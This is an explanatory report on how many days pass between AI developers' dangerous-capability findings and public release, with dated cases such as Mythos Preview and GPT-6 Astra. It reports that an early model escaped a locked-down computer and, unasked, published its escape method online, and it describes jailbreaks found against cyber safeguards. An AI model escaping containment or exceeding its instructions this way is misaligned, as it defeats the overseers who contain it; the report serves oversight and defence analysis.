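# How much time passes between a dangerous-capability finding and mass release of an AI model

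## Which dates mark the start and end of the warning

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. When a model has such an ability, or testers can't rule it out, the company may still launch it with added protections, and a popular product can then put it in front of hundreds of millions of people. If outsiders know about the finding, software makers can use the time before launch to repair flaws, and the organisations that run the software can install the repairs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last.

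The length of the interval depends on which start and end dates one chooses. For a single model, that choice can shorten the measured interval from three months to a week.

### Tests, thresholds and system cards

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, describes three common approaches. Comparison takes the least work. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) than an older model that the company already judged safe, the testers can usually stop there. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill that attackers need and lack, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, novices work through a stand-in for the core steps of an attack,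 some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds.

Comparisons take days. Bottleneck assessments take a few days to a couple of weeks once the testers have the model, and longer if they find something worrying. Simulations cost so much that the Frontier Model Forum doubts developers can run one for every model. So even a diligent company learns what its model can do some time after building it.

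A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance in a company's safety policy, that obliges the company to add safeguards when tests show a model has reached it. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies, nine of which used such thresholds. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given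 only a general goal.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a model that reaches Critical capability needs safeguards while it is still in development. Anthropic began with a similar scheme in 2023. It paired each capability level with required safeguards and committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

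Neither scheme bars a company from releasing a model with a dangerous capability. When a model crosses a threshold, the company must do more work, but it can launch the model as soon as it judges that work done. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first Critical-rated model, to the general public. No policy of this kind guarantees outsiders a particular number of days of warning.

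Outsiders usually learn of a finding from the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards (some companies call it a model card). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long and covers chemical, biological and cyber risks, attempts to break the safeguards, signs of deception or recklessness by the model, and ordinary benchmark scores. Developers tend to issue these documents at launch. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", which by itself gives the public no advance notice.

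### The dates in order

The table follows an invented model, Heron, from training to the point where anyone can download something as capable.

| Event | What happens | Invented date |
|---|---|---|
| First signs in training | Scores jump more than the developer expected | 9 February |
| Finding date | The developer concludes that Heron has, or may have, a dangerous capability | 2 March |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff start using Heron | 9 March |
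| Outside testing | Independent evaluators get access | 6 April |
| Notice date | The public can first learn of the finding | 20 May |
| Limited release | A small set of approved organisations gets Heron | 3 June |
| General release | Any paying or free customer can use it | 10 June |
| Mass use | Hundreds of millions of people use it | 5 August |
| Open-weight equivalent | Anyone can download and run a model of similar ability | 20 January |

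In practice, events don't always happen in this order. Staff may be using a model well before anyone reaches a conclusion about it, and a company may announce a finding on the same day it gives partners access.

The date of the first signs is the least definite. Developers can watch benchmark scores during training, and an unusual jump is a reason to test harder, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that a benchmark may reveal little about a model that hasn't yet had its later rounds of training. If scores jump in February but nobody concludes until March that the model has a dangerous capability, the finding dates from March.

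That conclusion can arrive in stages. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. Some weeks later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed the model met the threshold. The date of the first announcement is the better finding date, because by then OpenAI's suspicion was strong enough that it had already tightened its security and paused some internal work on the model.

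Internal deployment belongs on the list because some risks begin before external release. Misuse by people with few resources generally requires wide release, but a model that takes harmful actions on its own initiative is a risk as soon as staff start running it, and so is a model whose files a capable adversary could steal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections.

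Outside testing can lead to an earlier finding or correct an existing one, but evaluators often get too little time to do either. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), short testing periods produce shallow results. Results that an evaluator must keep confidential don't count as public notice, since nobody else can act on them.

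The open-weight date also needs careful interpretation. A model is *open-weight* if its developer has published its files, after which nobody can withdraw access. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of such releases, separates three things: the lag between two models' release dates, the time a particular attacker needs to obtain an adequate substitute, and the day of an actual attack or repair. If an open-weight model matches an earlier model's benchmark score, that establishes only when a model with that score was released.

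### Three subtractions

Three quantities come out of this list:

- **Finding to launch** = general release − finding date
- **Warning period** = general release − notice date
- **Head start** = general release − limited release

For Heron, the company knew about the finding 100 days before launch, the public knew 21 days before, and defenders had the model for 7 days before. A reporter could truthfully give any of these as the length of the warning.

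During the 100 days, the company could build and test its safeguards. During the 21 days, outsiders could prepare for Heron but not use it. A hospital, for example, might speed up its software updates or take an old server offline. For the last 7 days, approved defenders could use Heron to look for vulnerabilities in their own software.

The warning period can't be longer than the time from finding to launch, because nobody can announce a finding before making it. Here the difference between them is 79 days, during which only the company and those it confided in knew about the finding. The head start equals the warning period if the company goes public on the day its partners get access, and is longer if the partners get access in secret. If Heron's developer had said nothing publicly until it published a system card at launch, the warning period would have been zero, but the head start and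 the time from finding to launch would have been the same.

The head start should be measured separately because only defenders have the model during that time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic analysis of release decisions, argues that neither releasing a model to everyone nor withholding it from everyone gives one side an advantage, because the first equips both attackers and defenders and the second holds both back.

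None of the three subtractions uses the date of mass use as its endpoint. A skilled attacker needs only one account and can open it on the first day of general release, so the eight weeks between Heron's launch and its mass use add little protection against cyberattacks by professionals. Those weeks matter more for harms that grow with the number of users, such as the chance that several hundred million people include a patient novice with bad intentions.

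### When the model is out but the capability isn't

A company can release a model to the public while trying to withhold its dangerous capabilities. "General release" therefore increasingly means two events instead of one, the release of the model and the release of those capabilities.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic gave vetted partners Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted, and released Fable 5 to everyone with classifiers, which are automatic filters that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's apps, a request that trips a filter goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic found that Fable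 5 therefore performs about as well as the older model on cyber tasks. OpenAI split Astra in a similar way, releasing its most advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers.

Strictly, the warning period ends when the dangerous capability reaches the public. If a model launches with filters that block the capability, the period continues until someone finds a reliable way around them (a jailbreak) and shares it. Suppose Heron launches on 10 June, 21 days after the finding, with its dangerous functions blocked, and a working jailbreak spreads on 25 June. The warning period was 36 days. But if a criminal group had secretly found the same jailbreak on launch day, the warning period for that group was only 21 days, and no outsider could have known.

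Developers' own evidence suggests that safeguards are strong but imperfect. Anthropic judged its cyber protections "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor. An attacker who gets past the model's refusals still faces separate classifiers and monitoring, so the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse is not the success rate of a real attack.

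Even when a safeguard exists, it may not cover everyone with access to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors aren't the general public, and a gap in the filters isn't evidence of misuse.

A model's launch date is public, but deciding when its dangerous capability became widely available requires a judgement about how well the safeguards work. Counting to the launch date gives the shortest warning period, unless someone steals the model's weights before then. If the safeguards work at launch, the warning period continues until they fail or an equally capable open-weight model is released, whichever comes first.

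### Why the dates are hard to pin down

Many findings have no date. Anthropic organized its Fable and Mythos card by type of risk and by benchmark, with no section on when the tests took place. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra is a rare exception, since OpenAI wrote that it had reached its conclusion "last night". Without such a remark, one can only place the finding between the earliest plausible test and the card's publication, so the time from finding to launch has to be given as a range.

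The start date also depends on which version of the model the testers had. Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, at various points in training. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that outside testers of its older GPT-4o model worked for several months with snapshots at different stages of training and safety work. Results from an early snapshot, whether alarming or reassuring, may not hold for the finished model. Anthropic avoids this mismatch by reporting results from final snapshots unless it states otherwise. Those results are better evidence about the released model, but they are worse evidence about timing because an earlier snapshot may have shown the same capability weeks before. Even the finished model comes in more than one configuration. For example, the cyber results that OpenAI published for Astra reflect the access it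 gives approved defenders, not the default product.

The thresholds also change. Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to its safety policy lists four versions between February and May 2026, the last of which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework by August. The same test score could therefore count as a finding under one version but not the next. Test scores have also become less conclusive. Anthropic conceded in February that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research now required more subjective assessments than it would like.

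*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic determined in November that it had met a related threshold, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this finding on what it expected from *future* models. The finding therefore has a date, but there is no existing model whose launch could mark the end of the warning.

A finding can come after the launch. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with later ones. The time from finding to launch is then negative, and the public has the capability before anyone knows about it.

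Some models never launch, or haven't yet. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, apparently stronger than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily and that the company had no plans to release it. Any interval that began with tests on Model 2 is still running. Model 2 had no launch to prompt a system card, so news of it came in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic review that appeared on 14 August and covered events only up to 15 July. An average over released models alone leaves out the ones that companies have held back longest, so it will tend to understate the typical interval.

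## Developers' own reports: days from finding to launch

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a dangerous-capability finding for each of the six models below. Four of the announcements came on launch day, with no advance warning. The companies must have known earlier, but it's hard to establish how much earlier because only Astra has an exact finding date.

| Model | Capability and threshold | Earliest dated evidence | Notice date | General release | Days, evidence to release | Days, notice to release |
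|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Weapons of mass destruction; ASL-3, as a precaution | No test date; training data runs to March 2025 | Launch | May 2025 | At most 91 | 0 |
| ChatGPT agent | Biology; High, as a precaution | No test date; one outside test lasted two weeks | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | At least 14 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber; High, as a precaution | No test date; one test came after the GPT-5.2-Codex release | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | Probably under 57 | 0 |
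| Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber; no formal threshold | 24 February 2026, staff get access | 7 April 2026 | None; limited release on 7 April 2026 | 42, to limited release | None to count |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber and biology; High | 2 April 2026, outside biology test begins | 23 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber; Critical | 6 August 2026, finding | 7 August 2026 | After 1 September 2026 | More than 26 | More than 25 |

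ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) was the set of safeguards that Anthropic's policy required in 2025 for a model that could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table lists no threshold for Mythos Preview because Anthropic's policy did not require the company to withhold it. Anthropic kept it from general release because of its hacking skills. The Astra figures are minimums because, on 1 September, OpenAI had promised only that the model would be released "soon".

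All six models come from two companies. The table can't settle whether Google, Meta or xAI gives more warning or less.

### One dated test in five system cards

Five of the six rows are based on system cards, and the Astra row is based on two company posts. Only one of the five cards dates a capability test in the passages that explain the capability finding and the decision to release. That card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, examined two pre-release versions of the model from 2 to 9 April. It also reports cyber tests by the security company Irregular and by government institutes in the United States and Britain, but doesn't date them.

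The Mythos Preview card instead gives 24 February as the date when Anthropic's staff received an early version. The other three cards give no calendar date in those passages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) comes closest, reporting that the research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks trying to break the biological safeguards.

The companies have the missing dates. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company runs its dangerous-capability evaluations during training to get "early and regular snapshots" of what a model can do. Anthropic also tested snapshots of Claude Opus 4 throughout training. One team put the scores from all of them into a capabilities report, a second team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, then chose the level of safeguards.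 Printing the dates of these steps in the card would take one line and would hardly help an attacker.

### How to bound a missing date

Other dates can still put limits on the interval. Call the finding date F and the launch date L. If event A must have come before the finding and event B must have come after it, then A ≤ F ≤ B, and therefore

L − B ≤ L − F ≤ L − A.

An earlier event gives a maximum for the time from finding to launch, and a later event gives a minimum.

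For Claude Opus 4, the count starts at the end of data collection. Anthropic based its decision partly on release candidates, the near-final versions it was considering for launch, which were trained on web pages available as of March 2025. The decision therefore came no earlier than 1 March, and the model launched in May, so the two were at most 91 days apart. The actual gap was probably much shorter, because Anthropic still had to finish training the model and test it after collecting the data.

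The bound for GPT-5.3-Codex has to be inferred. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists results on a set of simulated attacks, one of which OpenAI had repaired after finding a flaw in it during the release of the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex. The newest model in the hacking scores OpenAI published on 10 December 2025 was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is older still, so GPT-5.2-Codex very probably came out after that date. GPT-5.3-Codex was tested later again, which would put its tests less than 57 days before its launch on 5 February.

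At least 14 days before ChatGPT agent launched, FAR.AI was attacking safeguards that OpenAI had built in case the model reached High capability in biology. OpenAI was therefore already acting on that possibility, though it may have made the formal decision later.

SecureBio's testing dates for GPT-5.5 reveal little about when OpenAI reached its own conclusion about the model's biology capabilities. SecureBio started testing 21 days before launch, so a testable version existed by then. If OpenAI waited for the complete results, it had at most 14 days to act on them before launch. But OpenAI was already treating the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, as High in biology, and may have reached the same view of GPT-5.5 from its own tests before SecureBio began.

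Internal deployment is also an imperfect starting point, because a developer may already be worried by then. Anthropic saw signs of unusual general ability in Mythos Preview during training and held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely. The 42 days in the table run from staff access, so they may leave out some of this earlier period of concern.

### Findings that consist of doubt

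In most of these cases, the developer hadn't shown that the model had the dangerous capability. Anthropic wrote that it could not "clearly rule out" the ASL-3 risks for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its earlier models had been on the cusp of the High threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of small gains could bring a model to that threshold even if no single gain looked important.

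The procedure for GPT-5.3-Codex was more mechanical. OpenAI had identified three skills behind past cyberattacks that caused severe harm: finding useful flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack at scale. It chose one benchmark for each:

- **Capture-the-flag challenges** are hacking puzzles in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden string of text. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex.
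- **CVE-Bench** asks the model to find and exploit real flaws in web applications. The score rose from 87% to 90%.
- **Cyber Range** asks for a complete attack on a simulated network. The share of scenarios solved rose from 53% to 80%.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's threshold on all three tests. OpenAI considered that necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, since the puzzles follow scripted paths and the simulated networks have no active defenders. The model also solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular gave it separately, but OpenAI still applied the High safeguards. Fortune (2026) quoted a launch-day post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'", which is more definite than anything in the card.

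I would not read these findings as false alarms, but they do complicate the count of days.

The time from finding to launch depends partly on how much evidence a company requires before it records a finding. If two companies launch identical models on the same day, the more cautious one, which records a finding as soon as it can't rule the capability out, will appear to have known for longer than the one that waits for proof. With Astra, the developer took 26 days, from 6 August to 1 September, to go from being unable to rule the capability out to believing the model had it.

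A company can start work on safeguards before the finding, so a short interval doesn't mean that it rushed them. OpenAI had worked on biological protections for more than a year before it launched ChatGPT agent, and on cyber protections for months before it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. It could start early because it expected its models to reach the thresholds, and it said so publicly twice.

### The forecasts of June and December 2025

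On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. It launched ChatGPT agent 29 days later, and Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product classified as High. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and treated its reasoning version as High too.

OpenAI gave the equivalent warning for hacking on 10 December 2025, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. Scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach its High capability level. GPT-5.3-Codex launched 57 days after the warning.

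Before its December post, OpenAI had already written in its November system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High cyber threshold in the near future. One did between 67 and 96 days later. Few hospital IT managers read the system cards of coding models, but the December post reached a wider audience, and Axios covered it the same day in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

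Neither forecast named a model, a date or a probability. The jump from 27% to 76% on capture-the-flag was good evidence that more capable models were coming, but a poor guide to which one would reach OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High and then treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, although the two did about equally well on capture-the-flag. The large improvement was on Cyber Range, which the December post didn't mention.

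OpenAI also described the High threshold differently in the two documents. In December, it meant building working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or giving meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. In February, it meant removing the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The descriptions overlap, so the 57 days are still a fair measure, but the event that ended them wasn't exactly the one OpenAI had forecast.

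A defender could use such a forecast for general preparation, such as installing overdue updates and checking backups, which helps whichever model arrives. But a hospital couldn't schedule extra staff for launch week, because it didn't know which week that would be. Fifty-seven days is also a short time to get new money out of an annual budget.

In its December post, OpenAI did offer a few defenders more concrete help. It described Aardvark, an AI agent that scans code for flaws and proposes repairs. Aardvark was then in private testing, and OpenAI planned to make it free for selected open-source projects, which could start work with the existing, weaker models. OpenAI also promised a trusted access programme to give vetted defenders fuller use of its models' cyber abilities. It opened that programme on 5 February, the day it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, so the programme gave defenders no head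 start. Ordinary logged-in customers had the model's advanced cyber functions by default that same day, subject to monitoring.

When OpenAI issued its June forecast about biological risk, Anthropic was already selling a model for which it couldn't rule out a comparable danger. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) noted that Anthropic had activated new precautions for Claude 4 the month before. The two companies' thresholds aren't identical, but a biosecurity official who counted 29 days of notice would have been considering only OpenAI's models.

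The defences that OpenAI recommended in June would also be slow to put in place. It called for stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders, better systems for detecting new pathogens, and protection of infrastructure against biological threats. A DNA supplier might tighten its screening rules within a month, but a national detection system would take longer to build. OpenAI planned its biodefence summit for July, the same month it released ChatGPT agent.

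Both forecasts came true within two months. Two successes are too few to establish how reliable such forecasts are, but they suggest that "upcoming" means weeks rather than years.

### Large gains under the same label

A threshold produces one finding, when a model first reaches it. Later models can become much more dangerous without producing another.

GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 launched 77 days apart, and OpenAI treated both as High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, GPT-5.4 solved five of eleven, and GPT-5.5 solved seven. The average cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had the models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts,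 while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex never completed it.

The simulated network lacked active defences, and the institute limited its conclusion to small, weakly protected organisations where the attacker already has a way in. Many clinics, schools and town councils fit that description. They got no advance notice of the change between February and April, which may have mattered more to them than the original crossing into High.

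OpenAI recognised the gain and reserved two uses for members of its trusted access programme: searching for flaws automatically on a large scale, and chaining several flaws into one attack. It is uncertain whether this kept those abilities from the public on 23 April. In six hours of expert work, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the institute could not check the final setup because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns.

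OpenAI also applied the same rating to more products. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 5 May, covers the first Instant model the company treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology. It appeared 12 days after GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, again rates both as High. On 6 August, 28 days later, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra. A defender who took the February launch as a sign that Critical might come next would have had 182 days to prepare for that finding, several times as long as either of OpenAI's explicit forecasts gave. But the February rating didn't indicate how long the next step would take.

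### Has the interval grown since GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and first published its Preparedness Framework that December. None of the framework's thresholds applied to GPT-4 at launch, so the model provides no baseline for the time between a finding and release.

The later models don't show a trend either. The interval was at most 91 days for Claude Opus 4, at least 14 for ChatGPT agent, probably under 57 for GPT-5.3-Codex and more than 26 for Astra. All four intervals could have been 30 days, and the published dates are too sparse to show whether the companies have become slower, faster or neither.

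Developers are clearly giving the public more notice before releasing some models. In 2025, and again with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, when a model first crossed a capability threshold, outsiders learned of it only once they could already use the model. In April, Anthropic disclosed what Mythos Preview could do while keeping it from general release. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for trusted partners, and it published a system card with the preview. In August, OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the morning after forming them, more than three weeks before release. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant during this period without such notice.

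The longest notice periods all concern hacking. That may be because the cyber findings were more alarming. Cybersecurity is the only area in which OpenAI has rated a model Critical, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview largely because of its cyber skills. Notice is also easier to act on in cybersecurity, since a software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it.

OpenAI has published two forecasts and an exact finding date, while Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview contain no equivalent. Anthropic has published the date its staff began using a model, which is missing from OpenAI's cards for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5. If both companies published the dates of first internal use, finding and launch for every model, anyone could calculate the time between them.

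## Two dated cases: Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra have the fullest public timelines of the six models, and both alarmed their developers with their hacking skills. Anthropic announced a limited release of Mythos Preview 12 to 42 days after finding the dangerous capability, and OpenAI began a limited release of Astra 28 days after its finding. Anthropic then waited 63 days before generally releasing a model of the same class, while OpenAI waited one day.

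### Mythos Preview, from staff access to Fable 5

| Day | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Not published | Signs of unusual ability in training, then a 24-hour review |
| 0 | 24 February | Staff get an early version |
| 30 | 26 March | Fortune reports on a leaked draft announcement |
| 42 | 7 April | System card, and limited release through Project Glasswing |
| 98 | 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations |
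| 105 | 9 June | General release of Claude Fable 5 |

Anthropic held the 24-hour review to check whether the model might do damage on its own inside the company's systems. Only a small group had access while a team ran about a dozen checks at once. The checks included replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and pressing the model to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. The review wasn't meant to measure how much the model would help an outside hacker, so it can't be used to date the hacking finding.

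It also missed the worst behaviour. In one test of an early version that staff were already using, a simulated user told the model to escape from a locked-down computer and message the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic concluded afterwards that the 24-hour limit had led the team to focus on the most blatant failures.

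The hacking finding probably came within days of 24 February. According to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher whom Anthropic pays to stress-test its models, first tried Mythos on a February evening in Bali, between events at a wedding. Anthropic had only just opened the model for internal review, and its abilities staggered Carlini. One researcher's alarm isn't a company's conclusion, but Anthropic had reached one by 26 March at the latest, because its draft announcement already described the model as far ahead of every other in hacking. If the finding came no earlier than staff access, the time from finding to limited release has these limits:

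- **Shortest:** 7 April − 26 March = 12 days
- **Longest:** 7 April − 24 February = 42 days

The public learned of the model by accident. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, on the evening of 26 March, that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including the draft announcement, in a data store that anyone could search. After Fortune contacted the company, Anthropic closed the store to searches, blamed human error, and confirmed that some customers were already trying the model.

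Strictly, the leak moves the notice date from 7 April to 26 March, which lengthens the warning period before Fable 5 from 63 days to 75. The notice date could be even earlier, because the store was open before Fortune's article appeared.

The extra 12 days were less useful to defenders than the 63 that followed. Fortune's readers learned that Anthropic feared a wave of AI-driven attacks and planned to give defenders a head start, but not which software had flaws or which defenders would get the model. A diligent company could have started clearing its backlog of updates that night, though a news story about an unreleased model was a weak reason to treat the work as an emergency.

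### Project Glasswing as a release decision

On 7 April Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used software, on terms that limited its use to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

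The company's reasoning depended on its forecast that models with similar skills would spread before long, possibly to developers with no commitment to safety. If the forecast was right, withholding Mythos Preview from everyone would have wasted the time available for repairs before attackers got an equivalent model.

CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source projects from a short description. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of its 1,507 tasks, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. An outside tester found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no earlier model had done. Anthropic also reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in real software that the makers hadn't known about. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security,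 that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting.

The model also had limits. It failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted code). In a test on an old version of Firefox, the testers had switched off some of the browser's defences. Almost every successful attack in that test relied on the same two bugs, both since fixed.

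Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. The main risks it assessed under the policy were known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Hacking had a separate chapter in the card but no threshold. Anthropic could therefore have sold Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April without breaking its policy, which also set no conditions for ending the restriction. The 63 days reflect a judgement Anthropic's leaders made that spring, and the interval could differ for the next model.

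Nor did every approved organisation get 63 days. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was longer. But in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, the company said it was extending access from roughly 50 organisations to about 150 more. Those newcomers had at most seven days before Fable 5 launched. Counting from the two announcements, the average head start per organisation was

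(50 × 63 + 150 × 7) ÷ 200 = 21 days.

A simple average weights a small software company the same as Microsoft, so it understates how much of the world's code got the longer period. Still, three quarters of the approved organisations had a week or less.

### Fable 5 was a different model

Anthropic said in April that it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Fable 5, which reached the public on 9 June, was a new model of the same class with filters for cybersecurity and biology. The 105 days therefore run from the first internal use of one model to the launch of another.

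If each model is counted separately, the interval for Mythos Preview has no end, because Anthropic never released it to the public. For Fable 5, the start is unknown because Anthropic hasn't published when it reached a conclusion about the model. If training ended in May, for example, the company had only a few weeks to study Fable 5 before launch, however long it had spent on Mythos Preview.

For defenders, the count by class is more useful. A hospital that needs to repair its servers doesn't care which set of weights will find the hole. From its point of view, 7 April was the official warning that models could now do this kind of work, and 9 June was the first day that an ordinary customer could open an account with such a model behind it. (Fable 5's first spell on the market ended after 12 June, but an attacker needs only one day to try a jailbreak.)

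The class count overstates how soon the public got the *capability*, because Fable 5 had filters. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If the filters held, the warning period for Mythos-level hacking was still running after 9 June. The official warning was therefore at least 63 days, unless someone stole the weights or released an equivalent model.

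### Astra, from finding to paid access

| Day | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2 August | OpenAI first describes Astra, in a post about mathematics |
| 0 | 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it can't rule out Critical hacking ability |
| 1 | 7 August | OpenAI publishes the conclusion |
| 12 | 18 August | OpenAI explains which training it has slowed or paused |
| 22 | 28 August | OpenAI restarts its large training run for later versions of Astra |
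| 26 | 1 September | OpenAI confirms the Critical level |
| 28 | 3 September | Limited release and system card |
| 29 | 4 September | Wider paid access begins |
| 33 | 8 September | General availability through Amazon's cloud |

Astra first came to public attention for a harmless skill, mathematics. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced in a Sunday post, apparently on 2 August, that the model had solved ten long-standing problems at a cost of about $2,000 each. That same week, OpenAI's security staff said at the Black Hat hacking conference that the company was slowing its testing to improve security.

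The finding followed within days. OpenAI based it on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and announced it on 7 August. The announcement dates the conclusion to the previous night, while OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates it to 7 August. The announcement is the better source because OpenAI wrote it within hours of the decision. This is the best-dated finding in the field, but its date is still uncertain by a day.

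The 7 August announcement gave no launch date. Axios reported that the timing was unclear and that the pause might delay any release. OpenAI did not tell the public that Astra was coming "soon" until 1 September, three days before wider paid access. Defenders therefore had 28 days to prepare for a release, but knew it was imminent only for the last three.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a post for business customers, says that the company rolled the model out internally "weeks before launch". It gives no exact date, so nobody can compare Astra with Mythos Preview starting from first use by staff.

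### What the tests of Astra found

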